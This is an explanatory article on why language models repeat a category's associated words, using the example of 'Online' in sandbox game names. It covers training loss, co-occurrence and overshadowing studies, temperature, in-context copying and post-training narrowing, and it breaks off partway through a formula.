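# Why language models repeat the words that accompany a category instead of applying the category

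## What is wrong with putting "Online" in every sandbox game name?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They write fluently about almost any category of thing, but they sometimes include words that usually accompany a category even when the category does not call for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone asks a chatbot for ten names for new sandbox games and gets Terraforge Online, Driftlands Online, Skyhollow Online and seven more that end the same way. The problem is that "Online" appears in all ten names, though none of them is wrong by itself, since a sandbox game may well be online and its publisher may well want to mention that in the title.

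Being online is at most a characteristic feature of sandbox games, meaning one that many members of a category have but that membership does not require. A defining feature is one that makes something a member. Putting "Online" in all ten names amounts to treating a characteristic feature as a defining one. Theories of categories disagree about how sharp this distinction is in general, but it is fairly easy to draw here.

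### What makes a game a sandbox

A sandbox game lets players experiment with its systems and pursue their own goals. The metaphor is of a child making a world out of sand. In *The History and Theory of Sandbox Gameplay*, Steve Breslin (2009) describes sandbox play as "more-or-less undirected free-play". He explains that, for a designer, a sandbox game has to reward all input, whereas a typical game has to respond to correct input. He dates the term to around 2000 and 2001, when *The Sims* and *Grand Theft Auto III* came out, but finds this kind of play in the space-trading game *Elite*, some sixteen years before designers had a word for it.

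Sandboxes are different from open worlds, though people often confuse them. An open world lets the player go anywhere, but there may be very little to do on arrival. *Microsoft Flight Simulator* lets the player fly across the whole map but not create or change anything, so it is an open world but not a sandbox. Breslin complained that in the early flight simulators there was "literally everywhere to go and nothing to do".

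This definition includes nothing about a game's title or an internet connection. Breslin discusses multiplayer games separately, and he counts even a solitary game of chess as a sandbox if the player is exploring what the rules allow. The designer Raph Koster also separated the two ideas in *CAN MMOs be sandboxes?* (An MMO is a massively multiplayer online game, in which large numbers of players share one persistent world.) He was answering a blogger who held that an MMO could not really be a sandbox, because each player's actions affect everyone else. Koster thought people usually associated MMOs with sandboxes, and pointed out that players called *Grand Theft Auto* and *Morrowind* "single-player MMOs" because of the freedom they offered. He concluded that what such games have in common is related to the space in which they take place, not to the presence of other players. Neither he nor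 the blogger thought a sandbox game had to be online.

A game can be a sandbox with or without "Online" in its name. *Minecraft* players build nearly anything they like out of blocks, *SimCity* players lay out a city and see how well it runs, and *Garry's Mod* players tinker with a game engine to make their own scenes and games. *EVE Online* is a space game that its developer, CCP Games, markets as a sandbox, and *Albion Online* is a medieval fantasy game in which players make all the equipment. Both offer comparable freedom inside a shared world and would still be sandboxes without "Online" in their titles.

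Two *SimCity* games come close to a controlled comparison. Players build cities in both the single-player *SimCity 4* (2003) and the massively multiplayer online *SimCity* (2013), and neither title includes "Online". Another pair is *Wurm Online*, a sandbox MMO that Markus Persson worked on, and *Minecraft*, which he designed later and whose name doesn't refer to a network.

However, "sandbox" has a narrower sense among people who play online role-playing games. Koster's *Sandbox vs themepark* explains that designers of a themepark MMO provide quests for players to follow, like rides, while designers of a sandbox MMO build a simulation and let events arise from its rules. To someone used to this distinction, a sandbox is a kind of online game, so a request for sandbox game names is a request for names of online games. Koster sees the same impulse towards simulation in *Minecraft*, but much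 writing about sandboxes assumes the narrower sense.

People make the same mistake about unrestricted combat between players that the ten names illustrate with "Online". *Ultima Online*, an early and influential sandbox MMO, let players attack one another freely, as did the well-known *EVE Online*. Koster observes that many players consequently identify sandboxes with such combat, though *Star Wars Galaxies*, another sandbox MMO he worked on, did without it. Engadget's *Working As Intended* (2014) likewise argued that such combat can be fun but is not the ingredient "that makes a sandbox a sandbox".

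People can also misplace the word "Online". A news report by Patrick Miller (2012), *CCP Online's three design pillars for sandbox MMOs*, calls the developer CCP Games "CCP Online" in its headline and text. Miller may have picked up the word from the company's game, *EVE Online*, or from GDC Online, the conference that hosted the talk he was reporting on. A single slip is little evidence about people in general and none about language models. It does suggest that a misplaced "Online" doesn't by itself show that a writer lacks the relevant concept, since Miller surely knew the difference between a company and a game.

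### How often the word appears in real titles

Counting titles on Wikipedia gives a rough idea of how common "Online" is in game names. Wikipedia has a list of massively multiplayer online role-playing games, or MMORPGs, and its article on sandbox games mentions many titles in passing. The counts below are for October 2026. Each title is counted as it appears in the list, so *Champions of Regnum*, formerly *Regnum Online*, is not an "Online" title. The counts for the sandbox article exclude footnotes and include each series only once.

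| Group of games | Titles | With "Online" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list of MMORPGs | 238 | 63 | 26% |
| Those on the list whose notes use the word "sandbox" | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Games and series named in Wikipedia's sandbox article | 39 | 1 | 3% |

The one title in the bottom row is *EVE Online*. The middle row is certainly an undercount, because the notes on *EVE Online* and *Albion Online* don't include the word "sandbox", although both games are marketed as sandboxes. Adding them would bring the middle row to four out of nine.

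These figures are only rough evidence, because volunteer editors chose the games on both pages. The MMORPG list includes games that closed long ago and some that never launched. The sandbox article mentions games to illustrate points, including a few, such as *Microsoft Flight Simulator*, as examples of games that aren't sandboxes. A count of titles also doesn't measure how often each one appeared in a model's training text. *World of Warcraft* and *Gekkeiju Online* each get one line in a list, but people have written vastly more about *World of Warcraft*.

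Still, "Online" seems to be much more common in the titles of online role-playing games than in those of sandbox games in general, so it is characteristic of one branch of sandbox games at best. Even among MMORPGs, roughly three titles in four seem to lack it. Someone who drew ten titles at random from the MMORPG list, with replacement, would get "Online" in all ten less than once in half a million tries. If a chatbot really did produce ten out of ten, mistaking sandbox games for MMORPGs could explain why the word appeared, but something else would have to explain why it appeared in every title.

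### Some vocabulary

Language models work on tokens, short stretches of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. To write a sentence, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The prompt is the text a user or developer supplies for the model to continue or answer.

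A language model first learns to predict text from its training data, usually an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. In this stage, it learns to link words that tend to appear together. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, using example answers, human preferences or rewards, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text.

A surface cue is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model can respond to without using its meaning in the task. The word "sandbox" in the request would be a surface cue if it made the model more likely to put "Online" in a name, whatever the user meant by "sandbox".

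A spurious correlation is a link between two features that holds in the training data but doesn't follow from the task or category itself. For example, *Albion Online* is developed by a Berlin studio named Sandbox Interactive, so a page that names the game and its developer will put "Online" near "Sandbox". It would do so even if the game gave its players no freedom.

A shortcut is a rule based on a spurious correlation that works on familiar data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. The rule "If the text mentions a sandbox game, end the title with Online" would work passably on articles about *EVE Online*, *Wurm Online* and *Albion Online*. It would fail on *Minecraft*, and fail badly for a user whose new game runs on one computer with no connection, because the title would imply online play that the game lacks.

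### What could produce the ten names

If the ten names did appear exactly as described, at least five different things could explain them. The list alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so we can't conclude from it that the model has no idea what a sandbox game is.

Perhaps the model confuses sandbox games with online role-playing games. It would then be applying a category, but the wrong one, and would presumably make other mistakes too, such as describing guilds and servers when someone asks what the games are like. The model could have learned this confusion from the many texts that use "sandbox" in the narrower sense Koster describes.

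Another possible cause is co-occurrence, the appearance of two words near each other in text, usually counted over a whole collection. If "sandbox" and "Online" often appear close together, "sandbox" may raise the probability of "Online" without the model using any concept of a game type. Such a model might define a sandbox game well when asked, and still write "Online" when asked for names.

A third account doesn't require a strong link between the words. The model writes the names one after another, and each name becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If the first happened to end in "Online", perhaps by a one-in-four chance, the second might too, and by the fourth the list would have a visible pattern for the model to continue. The other nine endings would then be copied from the first rather than chosen independently, so the ten names would be much weaker evidence of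 such a link than they look.

A model, or the procedure that picks its tokens, may also favour the most typical answer over other possible ones. In an invented example, "Online" has a 30 per cent chance of being the last word of a name, and no other word has more than 5 per cent. A procedure that always picks the most likely word will end every name with "Online", even if the model estimates the word's frequency reasonably well.

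Finally, the prompt may have been ambiguous, in which case there may be no error to explain. If the user had just been discussing *EVE Online*, or had asked on behalf of a studio that makes MMOs, "sandbox game" would naturally mean an online one. Ten names with the same ending would still be dull, but they wouldn't show that the model had misunderstood the category.

These explanations are compatible. Word association might produce the first "Online", and the model might then copy it into the other nine names. An ambiguous prompt might also make the model favour MMORPGs, and a preference for typical answers might then lead it to put "Online" in every name. The distinctions still matter, because a change that fixes one cause can leave another untouched. Asking for each name in a fresh conversation would stop the model from copying its earlier names, but would not fix a confusion of categories.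 Adding "these are offline, single-player games" to the prompt would remove the ambiguity, but a model that responds only to the word "sandbox" might still add "Online".

"Pattern matching", which people often give as the reason for lists like this one, is a loose name for several of the explanations above. It fits a model that follows co-occurring words, copies its own earlier names, or settles on the typical answer. It can even be stretched to fit the confusion of categories, since recognising a category also involves finding patterns. The phrase may well be true of the ten names, but it doesn't identify which of these things happened. More importantly, it leaves open whether the model has a usable concept of a sandbox game that the request failed to make it apply.

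A literature search found no published measurement of how often any language model puts "Online" in the names of sandbox games, or of what happens when the request is reworded. The example is therefore an illustration rather than a finding, and any figure given for it without a named source is invented.

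## How does next-word training tie a word to a category?

Initial training only makes a language model better at predicting text. Nobody tells the model what a sandbox game is, so any link between "sandbox" and "Online" has to come from this training, which works the same way whether or not the link has anything to do with what makes a game a sandbox.

### What the training loss rewards

At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty called the loss:

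loss = −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 90 per cent, 1.2 if it gave 30 per cent, and 3.9 if it gave 2 per cent. To reduce the loss, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

The formula depends only on a probability, not on whether there was a good reason for the prediction. Any feature of the preceding text that makes the next token easier to predict will lower the loss, whether or not it defines the category. Suppose a page describes a game in which players dig, build and set their own goals. These features make it a sandbox game, but they don't help predict the word "Online" in its title if they are equally common in games with and without that word. The name of a publisher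 that makes only MMOs helps a great deal, even though the publisher isn't part of what defines a sandbox game.

Next-token prediction can teach a model a category's defining features, because knowing them helps it predict other text. A writer who calls a game a sandbox will probably go on to say what players can build in it, and a model that has learned what sandbox games are like will predict those sentences better. But this training doesn't separate the concept from everything else that tends to accompany the word.

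Over many examples, the model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, given the features it responds to. If "Online" appears in 30 per cent of sandbox game names, and the model responds only to the word "sandbox", the best probability it can give "Online" is 30 per cent. It can lower its loss further only by responding to other features as well.

### An example with numbers

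All the numbers in this example are invented. A text collection mentions sandbox games by name 1,000 times. Of these mentions, 400 are on pages about online role-playing games, where 72 per cent of the names include "Online". The other 600 are on pages of other kinds, where 2 per cent do. That makes 288 and 12 mentions with "Online", or 300 out of 1,000, so the overall rate is 30 per cent. (The 72 per cent can be far above the 26 per cent in Wikipedia's list of MMORPGs because it counts mentions, not titles.)

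Suppose also that only 3 per cent of all game mentions include "Online". The table compares three models on the 1,000 sandbox mentions. Each name counts as a single yes-or-no prediction to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the model responds to | Probability it gives "Online" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the text is naming a game | 3% | 1.07 |
| The word "sandbox" | 30% | 0.61 |
| The word "sandbox" and the kind of page | 72% or 2% | 0.30 |

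Learning the link with "sandbox" lowers the loss by 0.46, and learning to distinguish the kinds of page lowers it by another 0.31. A model could make both improvements without any information about what players do in a sandbox game.

Now suppose someone asks for names for an offline, single-player sandbox game. If such games have names like those on the 600 other pages, "Online" should appear in about 2 per cent of the names. A model that responds only to "sandbox" still uses it in 30 per cent, fifteen times too often. If each name is chosen independently, a list of ten has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one "Online" at the 2 per cent rate, and a 97 per cent chance at the 30 per cent rate.

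A model that takes account of "offline" predicts text better than one that ignores it, so it has the lowest loss in the table (bottom row). But the average improvement may be very small. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 mentions come with an explicit statement that the game is offline, and the model has no other clue to the kind of page. Using the statement would reduce the loss by about 0.28 on each of those ten mentions, which is less than 0.003 when averaged over all 1,000. Training therefore pushes the model much harder towards the common association than towards the rare condition that should override it.

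### Which links a network learns first

Which patterns a neural network learns depends both on how much they improve its predictions and on how easy they are to learn. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple patterns first, or to rely on them alone, simplicity bias.

Shah and colleagues (2020) give an extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They trained networks to sort lists of numbers into two classes. For one of the numbers, a single cut-off separated the classes. Each of the others also separated the classes, but needed several cut-offs because the classes alternated in bands. The networks could therefore have used any of the numbers, or all of them.

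After training, the researchers scrambled the features to see which ones the networks depended on. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the networks' score to 0.5, which is chance, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0, which is perfect. The networks had learned to use only the simple feature and ignore the complex ones, which were just as good as evidence. This held for several types of network, and adding more complex features didn't change it.

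It is hard to say how much of this applies to large language models. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data, because no general definition of a "feature" exists for natural data. For instance, one of the datasets that Shah and colleagues used joins pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs. Their simple feature also predicted the class perfectly, so a network that had learned it had little loss left to remove. By contrast, the word "sandbox" leaves plenty of uncertainty about "Online", so learning about the page can still reduce a language model's loss, though perhaps not by much when the condition to be learned is rare in training.

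Research on real language models shows that they learn simple statistics first but may not keep relying on them. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) had found that image classifiers initially rely on simple statistics such as averages, and only later on more complicated ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) looked for the same order in Pythia, a family of open language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published copies of the models from many stages of training, so the researchers could test what the models had learned by each stage.

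The test used two kinds of nonsense text. The first matched the single-token frequencies of Pythia's training data but was otherwise random, and the second also matched the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens. A model that had learned only how common each token is would do well on the first kind, and one that had also learned which tokens follow which would do well on the second.

Within the first few hundred training steps, the models reached their best early performance on the single-token text and then on the pair text. Performance on both worsened until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that nonsense text doesn't have. The loss later fell again. Belrose and colleagues think it fell because the models had learned to pick up a passage's statistics while processing it, and the timing in the largest model fits that explanation. The results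 varied very little across random starting points.

This is better evidence about language models than the experiment with artificial features, but it doesn't cover the sandbox case. The researchers left out pairs with a gap between the tokens, such as "sandbox" and an "Online" several words later, because counting them would have taken too much memory. The order in which a model learns patterns also doesn't show which ones it relies on after training. The smaller Pythia models became worse at the nonsense text again late in training, which Belrose and colleagues suggest may be because more sophisticated patterns had displaced the early ones. A model plausibly links "sandbox" with "Online" before it learns how "offline" should change that link. The most direct way to find out whether the early link survives is to look at the errors of trained models.

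### Errors that match the word counts

If a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often words appear together in it and compare the counts with the model's mistakes. This can show a correlation, but not that the word frequencies caused the mistakes.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and three smaller models. All four were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public text collection. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 kinds of fact. For each sentence, they counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and the right answer.

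The models did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared in the same document. Asked where Tim Mitchell was born, GPT-J answered London instead of Detroit. His name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. GPT-J also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia, and the wrong answer again had the higher count, 5,167 to 1,744. Larger models and fine-tuned models, which were trained further on a smaller set of chosen examples, got more facts right overall. But accuracy was still linked to co-occurrence, even for facts in the fine-tuning examples.

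In 38 per cent of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. The figure was 15 per cent where the right answer appeared in most of the documents that mentioned the subject, and 95 per cent where it appeared in almost none. Some of that contrast is bound to happen, because if the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any plausible wrong answer will appear with it more often, whatever made the model choose it. The model has also had few chances to learn a fact that few documents mention, so it may have been guessing rather than overriding a fact it had learned. The other 62 per cent of mistakes need another explanation.

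The sentence pattern alone can also make a model favour an answer. *UniArk* (2024), a study of the same kind of factual prompt, reports that models favoured some answers even when the prompt left out the subject. Answers that ranked high without the subject tended to rank high with it too. So GPT-J may have answered "London" partly because of the words "was born in", not only because of Tim Mitchell's name.

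In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe what they call knowledge overshadowing, the closest match to the offline sandbox game. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Overshadowing happens when a prompt contains two conditions and the model answers as though there were only one. Condition A overshadows condition B when p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A), where y is what the model writes. In the invented example, A is "sandbox", B is "offline", and overshadowing would mean the probability of "Online" stays near 30 per cent after the user has ruled out online play.

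The researchers looked for this in Olmo, a model whose training data is public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training data contained 431 relevant mentions of the male version of the condition and none of the female version. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. The imbalance was much smaller in that case, with 11,365 positive mentions and 7,265 negative ones, so imbalance alone doesn't convincingly explain the answer. A handful of prompts also can't establish how often such errors occur.

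More recent models show a similar correlation. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They measured how closely the things named in the question and in the model's answer were associated on Wikipedia by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. When the association was stronger, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts, even when the answer was wrong. In the smaller models, methods for detecting false answers also worked less well as the association grew stronger.

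When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. This is consistent with the model following an association with her profession instead of recalling a fact about her. However, her name is also more closely associated with the wrong answer (0.0006) than with the right one (0.0002), so her profession may not be the only cause.

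### Errors that appear when researchers change the data

Controlled experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers choose the training data, change one thing about it, and see how the errors change. Two groups have varied the strength of associations between words in this way, and both found that stronger associations produced more errors of the kind they predicted.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on questions about invented facts, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. The questions were about the times and places of events, people's genders, and statements with and without "not". In each case, two groups of questions shared much of their wording but differed in one condition and in their answers. The researchers made one group 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as common as the other. They then asked about the rare condition and counted how often a model gave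 the common answer.

They divided this error rate by the rate at which the model gave the common answer when that answer was correct. Without this division, a model that had learned very little could seem unaffected by the association, because it would rarely give the common answer in either case. The table shows some of the resulting percentages. Its bottom two rows come from a version in which the "questions" and "answers" were random strings of tokens.

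| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time of an event | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Pythia-410M, time of an event | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, negation | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, random strings | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-160M, random strings | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |

The more lopsided the data, the more often the models ignored the rare condition. The strings were random, so they had no meaning for a model to misunderstand, and shared wording and unequal frequency were enough to cause the error. Larger models were generally more prone to it than smaller ones. The researchers think the models were over-generalising, or applying a common pattern to cases it doesn't fit. In support of this, they found that increasing weight decay, a training setting that usually helps a network generalise, raised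 the error rate.

A follow-up by much the same group tried to turn these results into a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial sequences and varied one factor at a time. For the ratio P between common and rare examples, the error rate R followed

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. This means that multiplying the ratio by ten always adds the same amount to the error rate, whether it goes from 2:1 to 20:1 or from 10:1 to 100:1. Formulas of the same form fitted the size of the model and the length of the prompt relative to the condition. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", by the researchers' count, "singer" is one token out of seven, so the relative length is 7. A model answered this prompt with Kim Jong Un.

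The researchers also used the formulas to predict the error rates of models they had fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 per cent of the actual rate, which is surprisingly accurate for formulas derived from artificial data. But the formulas can hold only over a limited range, because they have no upper limit and an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters, so the finding that larger models do worse may not extend to today's much larger ones.

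For commercial models, whose training data isn't public, the researchers could only vary the prompt. They asked GPT-4o for the chance that a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it. It answered 0 per cent to a short version of the question and 50 per cent to a longer one that described the rest of the apparatus. In the original thought experiment the cat starts out alive, and the longer version presumably resembled it enough to outweigh the word "dead". If the same thing happens with game names, a model would be more likely to ignore a single "offline" in a long request than in a short one. This is only one example, though, and the researchers didn't control GPT-4o's training data.

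The other group, Wang and colleagues, invented 20,000 people and linked their surnames to their personal details. Each person had a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. The researchers assigned certain details to each surname, much as surnames ending in "kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. A number ρ, between 0 and 1, set the strength of the link. At ρ = 0, the surname was unrelated to the person's details. At ρ = 0.9, a person had a 90% chance of getting the detail assigned to their surname, and otherwise got one at random.

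Models with up to about a billion parameters then learned from descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 different wordings for each person. Every description was true within the invented world. But as ρ increased, the models became more likely to give the detail associated with a surname when asked about people who were not in the training data. They did this because of how the training loss scores predictions. If nine in ten people with a surname were born in one city, a model minimises its expected loss on a stranger with that surname by giving the city a probability of about 90 per cent.

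It also explains why the resulting errors are hard to detect. The researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and made strangers by changing their middle names. They asked a model where everyone was born, and tested whether five detection methods could distinguish its answers about the original people from those about the strangers. Some methods use the model's probabilities, assuming that a model is less confident when it makes something up, and others use its internal activity. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most had become unreliable by ρ = 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the profiles. The surname was enough to make the model confident, so a confident answer no longer meant that it had learned anything about the person.

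Fine-tuning the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people didn't solve this. The researchers tested them on 5,000 people they had learned about and 5,000 they had not. When the correlation was stronger, the models answered "I don't know" less often about unfamiliar people and also answered fewer questions correctly about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

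However, the models hardly ever got a detail wrong for someone they had learned about. Nearly all their lost accuracy on these people came from responding "I don't know" when they should have given the detail. So the surname link mostly filled gaps in what a model had learned, whereas in the overshadowing experiments the common answer displaced a rarer one that was also in the training data. Inventing a name for a new game is more like guessing a stranger's birthplace than recalling a familiar person's, because there is no correct name to recall. The model has only its general associations and what the user specified.

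In a variation on the experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the kind of detail a question asked for to the question's wording instead of to the surname. The wording is a surface cue because it has no bearing on whether the model knows the answer. Without the link, a detection method based on the model's probabilities was almost perfect. As the link grew stronger, the method's performance fell sharply, and the models refused fewer questions about strangers.

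Together, the controlled experiments show that frequent associations in training data can cause errors even when all the data is true. They don't show how much such associations contribute to the errors of a commercial chatbot. Web text contains overlapping associations, many of them weaker than the planted ones, and often includes examples that would correct them.

### When following frequencies is right

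Frequencies can still help a model answer correctly. If you know only that a person's surname is Ivanov, it is reasonable to guess that the family has Russian or Bulgarian roots. Kang and Choi found that just choosing the candidate that shared the most documents with the subject worked well on their test. When they limited the candidates to answers of the right kind, such as cities for a question about a birthplace, this rule got about 60 per cent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did.

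Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't generalise well without picking up such associations. In their mathematical model, labels are 99 per cent predictable in some regions of the data and random elsewhere. They prove that certain prediction methods, if they generalise well, will be confident throughout the predictable regions, even about new cases. A method that only memorises its examples avoids this false confidence, but it can't make useful predictions about new cases. The proof applies to large language models only through an approximation that treats neural networks as extremely wide, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a proof about chatbots. It still shows that the same tendency can produce both sensible guesses and confident errors.

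In the sandbox example, a 30 per cent chance of "Online" may be reasonable if a user asks only for the name of an existing sandbox game. If the user adds that the game is offline, the frequencies support a 2 per cent chance instead. The model's mistake is therefore using the statistic for sandbox games in general when it needed the one for offline sandbox games, not relying on statistics instead of a definition.

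A user who asks for new names wants good suggestions, not a prediction about existing text. The share of mentions that include "Online" depends on which games people have written about most, which is a poor guide to naming a new game, so a model that matched that share exactly could still give bad suggestions. But it would hardly ever put "Online" in all ten names. For that to happen, something else would have to amplify the rate learned in training.

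## Why would a common word turn up in every name?

If each name independently had a 30 per cent chance of containing "Online", as in the invented example, all ten names would contain it in about six lists per million. Three things could raise that rate: the procedure that picks the tokens, the names already in the list, and post-training.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting of the procedure that picks each token. It makes the choice more predictable when low and more varied when high. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the procedure picks it with probability

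qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so a token that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and a setting of 0 normally means always picking that token.

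Suppose the model gives "Online" a probability of 0.30 after "Terraforge", and gives seven other endings, such as "Worlds" and "Frontier", 0.10 each. The figures in the last column hold if each name is independent of the others.

| Temperature | Share of names with "Online" | Chance of ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 44% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

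This works only because "Online" was already the most likely continuation. If the only alternative is to end the title after "Terraforge", with a probability of 70 per cent, the share of "Online" falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent at T = 0.5 and to zero at T = 0. "Online" starts at 30 per cent in both cases, so the difference comes from how the other 70 per cent is divided. Plenty of real games have one-word titles, so "Online" may not be more likely than ending the title there.

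### Copying earlier names

Earlier names in a list can influence later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) traced much of a model's use of earlier text to a mechanism called an induction head. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head, working with another head in an earlier layer, finds a place where the current token occurred before and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Terraforge Online" is already in the text and the model has just written "Terraforge" again, the induction head makes "Online" more likely.

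*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters depend on induction heads by setting the output of every such head to zero. The two smaller models then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

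A list of new names is harder to explain, because "Driftlands" has not occurred before and an attention head that matches only identical tokens would have nothing to copy. The head would need to match on something looser, such as being the last piece of an invented title. Experiments with artificial sequences don't show whether heads do this in lists of names.

Repetition also tends to reinforce itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) repeated a sentence in a model's context and measured how likely the model was to repeat it again. In one example, the probability of the word "located" rose almost steadily with each repetition. A possible reason, mentioned in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), is that training text often contains a lot of repetition, so a model can lower its loss by learning to continue it.

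An urn gives a rough idea of what copying could do to the names. It starts with 0.30 of a ball marked "Online" and 0.70 of a ball marked "other", a total weight of 1. Each name is a draw in proportion to the weights, after which one whole ball of the kind drawn goes in. After n names, k of them with "Online", the chance that the next name has the word is

(0.30 + k) / (1 + n)

The chance that the next name contains "Online" rises from 0.30 to 0.65 after one name with the word and to 0.77 after two. All five names in a list contain it 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.24 per cent if the names were independent. These figures are only illustrative, because the starting weight of 1 is arbitrary. With a weight of 10, the first "Online" would raise the chance only from 0.30 to 0.36.

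Copying of this kind leaves the average share of "Online" across many lists at 30 per cent, but it makes the individual lists more uniform. Among lists of ten names, 6.6 per cent have the word in every name and 38 per cent don't have it at all. Making the same request many times in fresh conversations could therefore distinguish copying from low temperature. Copying would produce some lists full of "Online" and others without it, whereas a low temperature that favoured the word would put it in nearly every list.

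The two effects are much stronger together. The next table combines the urn with the seven rival endings. As long as every name so far has ended in "Online", the rivals share the remaining probability equally.

| | All five names | All ten names |
|---|---|---|
| Independent names, T = 1 | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| Independent names, T = 0.5 | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Copying, T = 1 | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Copying, T = 0.5 | 53% | 52% |

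Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first name. Copying can make "Online" the more likely choice even when it starts out less likely. If the only alternative is to end the title, "Online" has a 16 per cent chance of appearing in the first name at T = 0.5. But if it does appear, the urn gives it a 65 per cent chance in the second name, which the low temperature raises to 78 per cent.

Chatbots often give more varied answers in a list than in separate conversations, which is some evidence against simple copying as the explanation. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from separate requests scored 1.83 and jokes from a single list scored 2.93, although stories showed almost no difference. A model that only copied would have produced more similar jokes in the list. However, people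 rated whole jokes, and the names in a list can all start with different words and still end with the same one.

### Post-training

Low temperature can't be the whole explanation for chatbots, because they repeat themselves even at T = 1. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. In 200 separate calls at T = 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30. On some tasks of this kind, the leading answer was so much more probable than the other that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

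The researchers also compared three open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, before and after post-training. They measured what share of the answers would have to change to match the requested distribution. For all three base models, which have only learned to predict text, the share was about 20 per cent. For the post-trained versions, it was 34, 45 and 54 per cent. So the base models weren't reliable either, but post-training made them worse. Extra training on ordinary text and code, without instructions, didn't have this effect.

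Zhang and colleagues have a theory of why post-training narrows a model's answers. Developers often pay people to compare or rate answers, and train the model towards the ones that score well. The researchers argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

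Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. A common form of post-training maximises this score while penalising the model, with a weight β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best the model can then do is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

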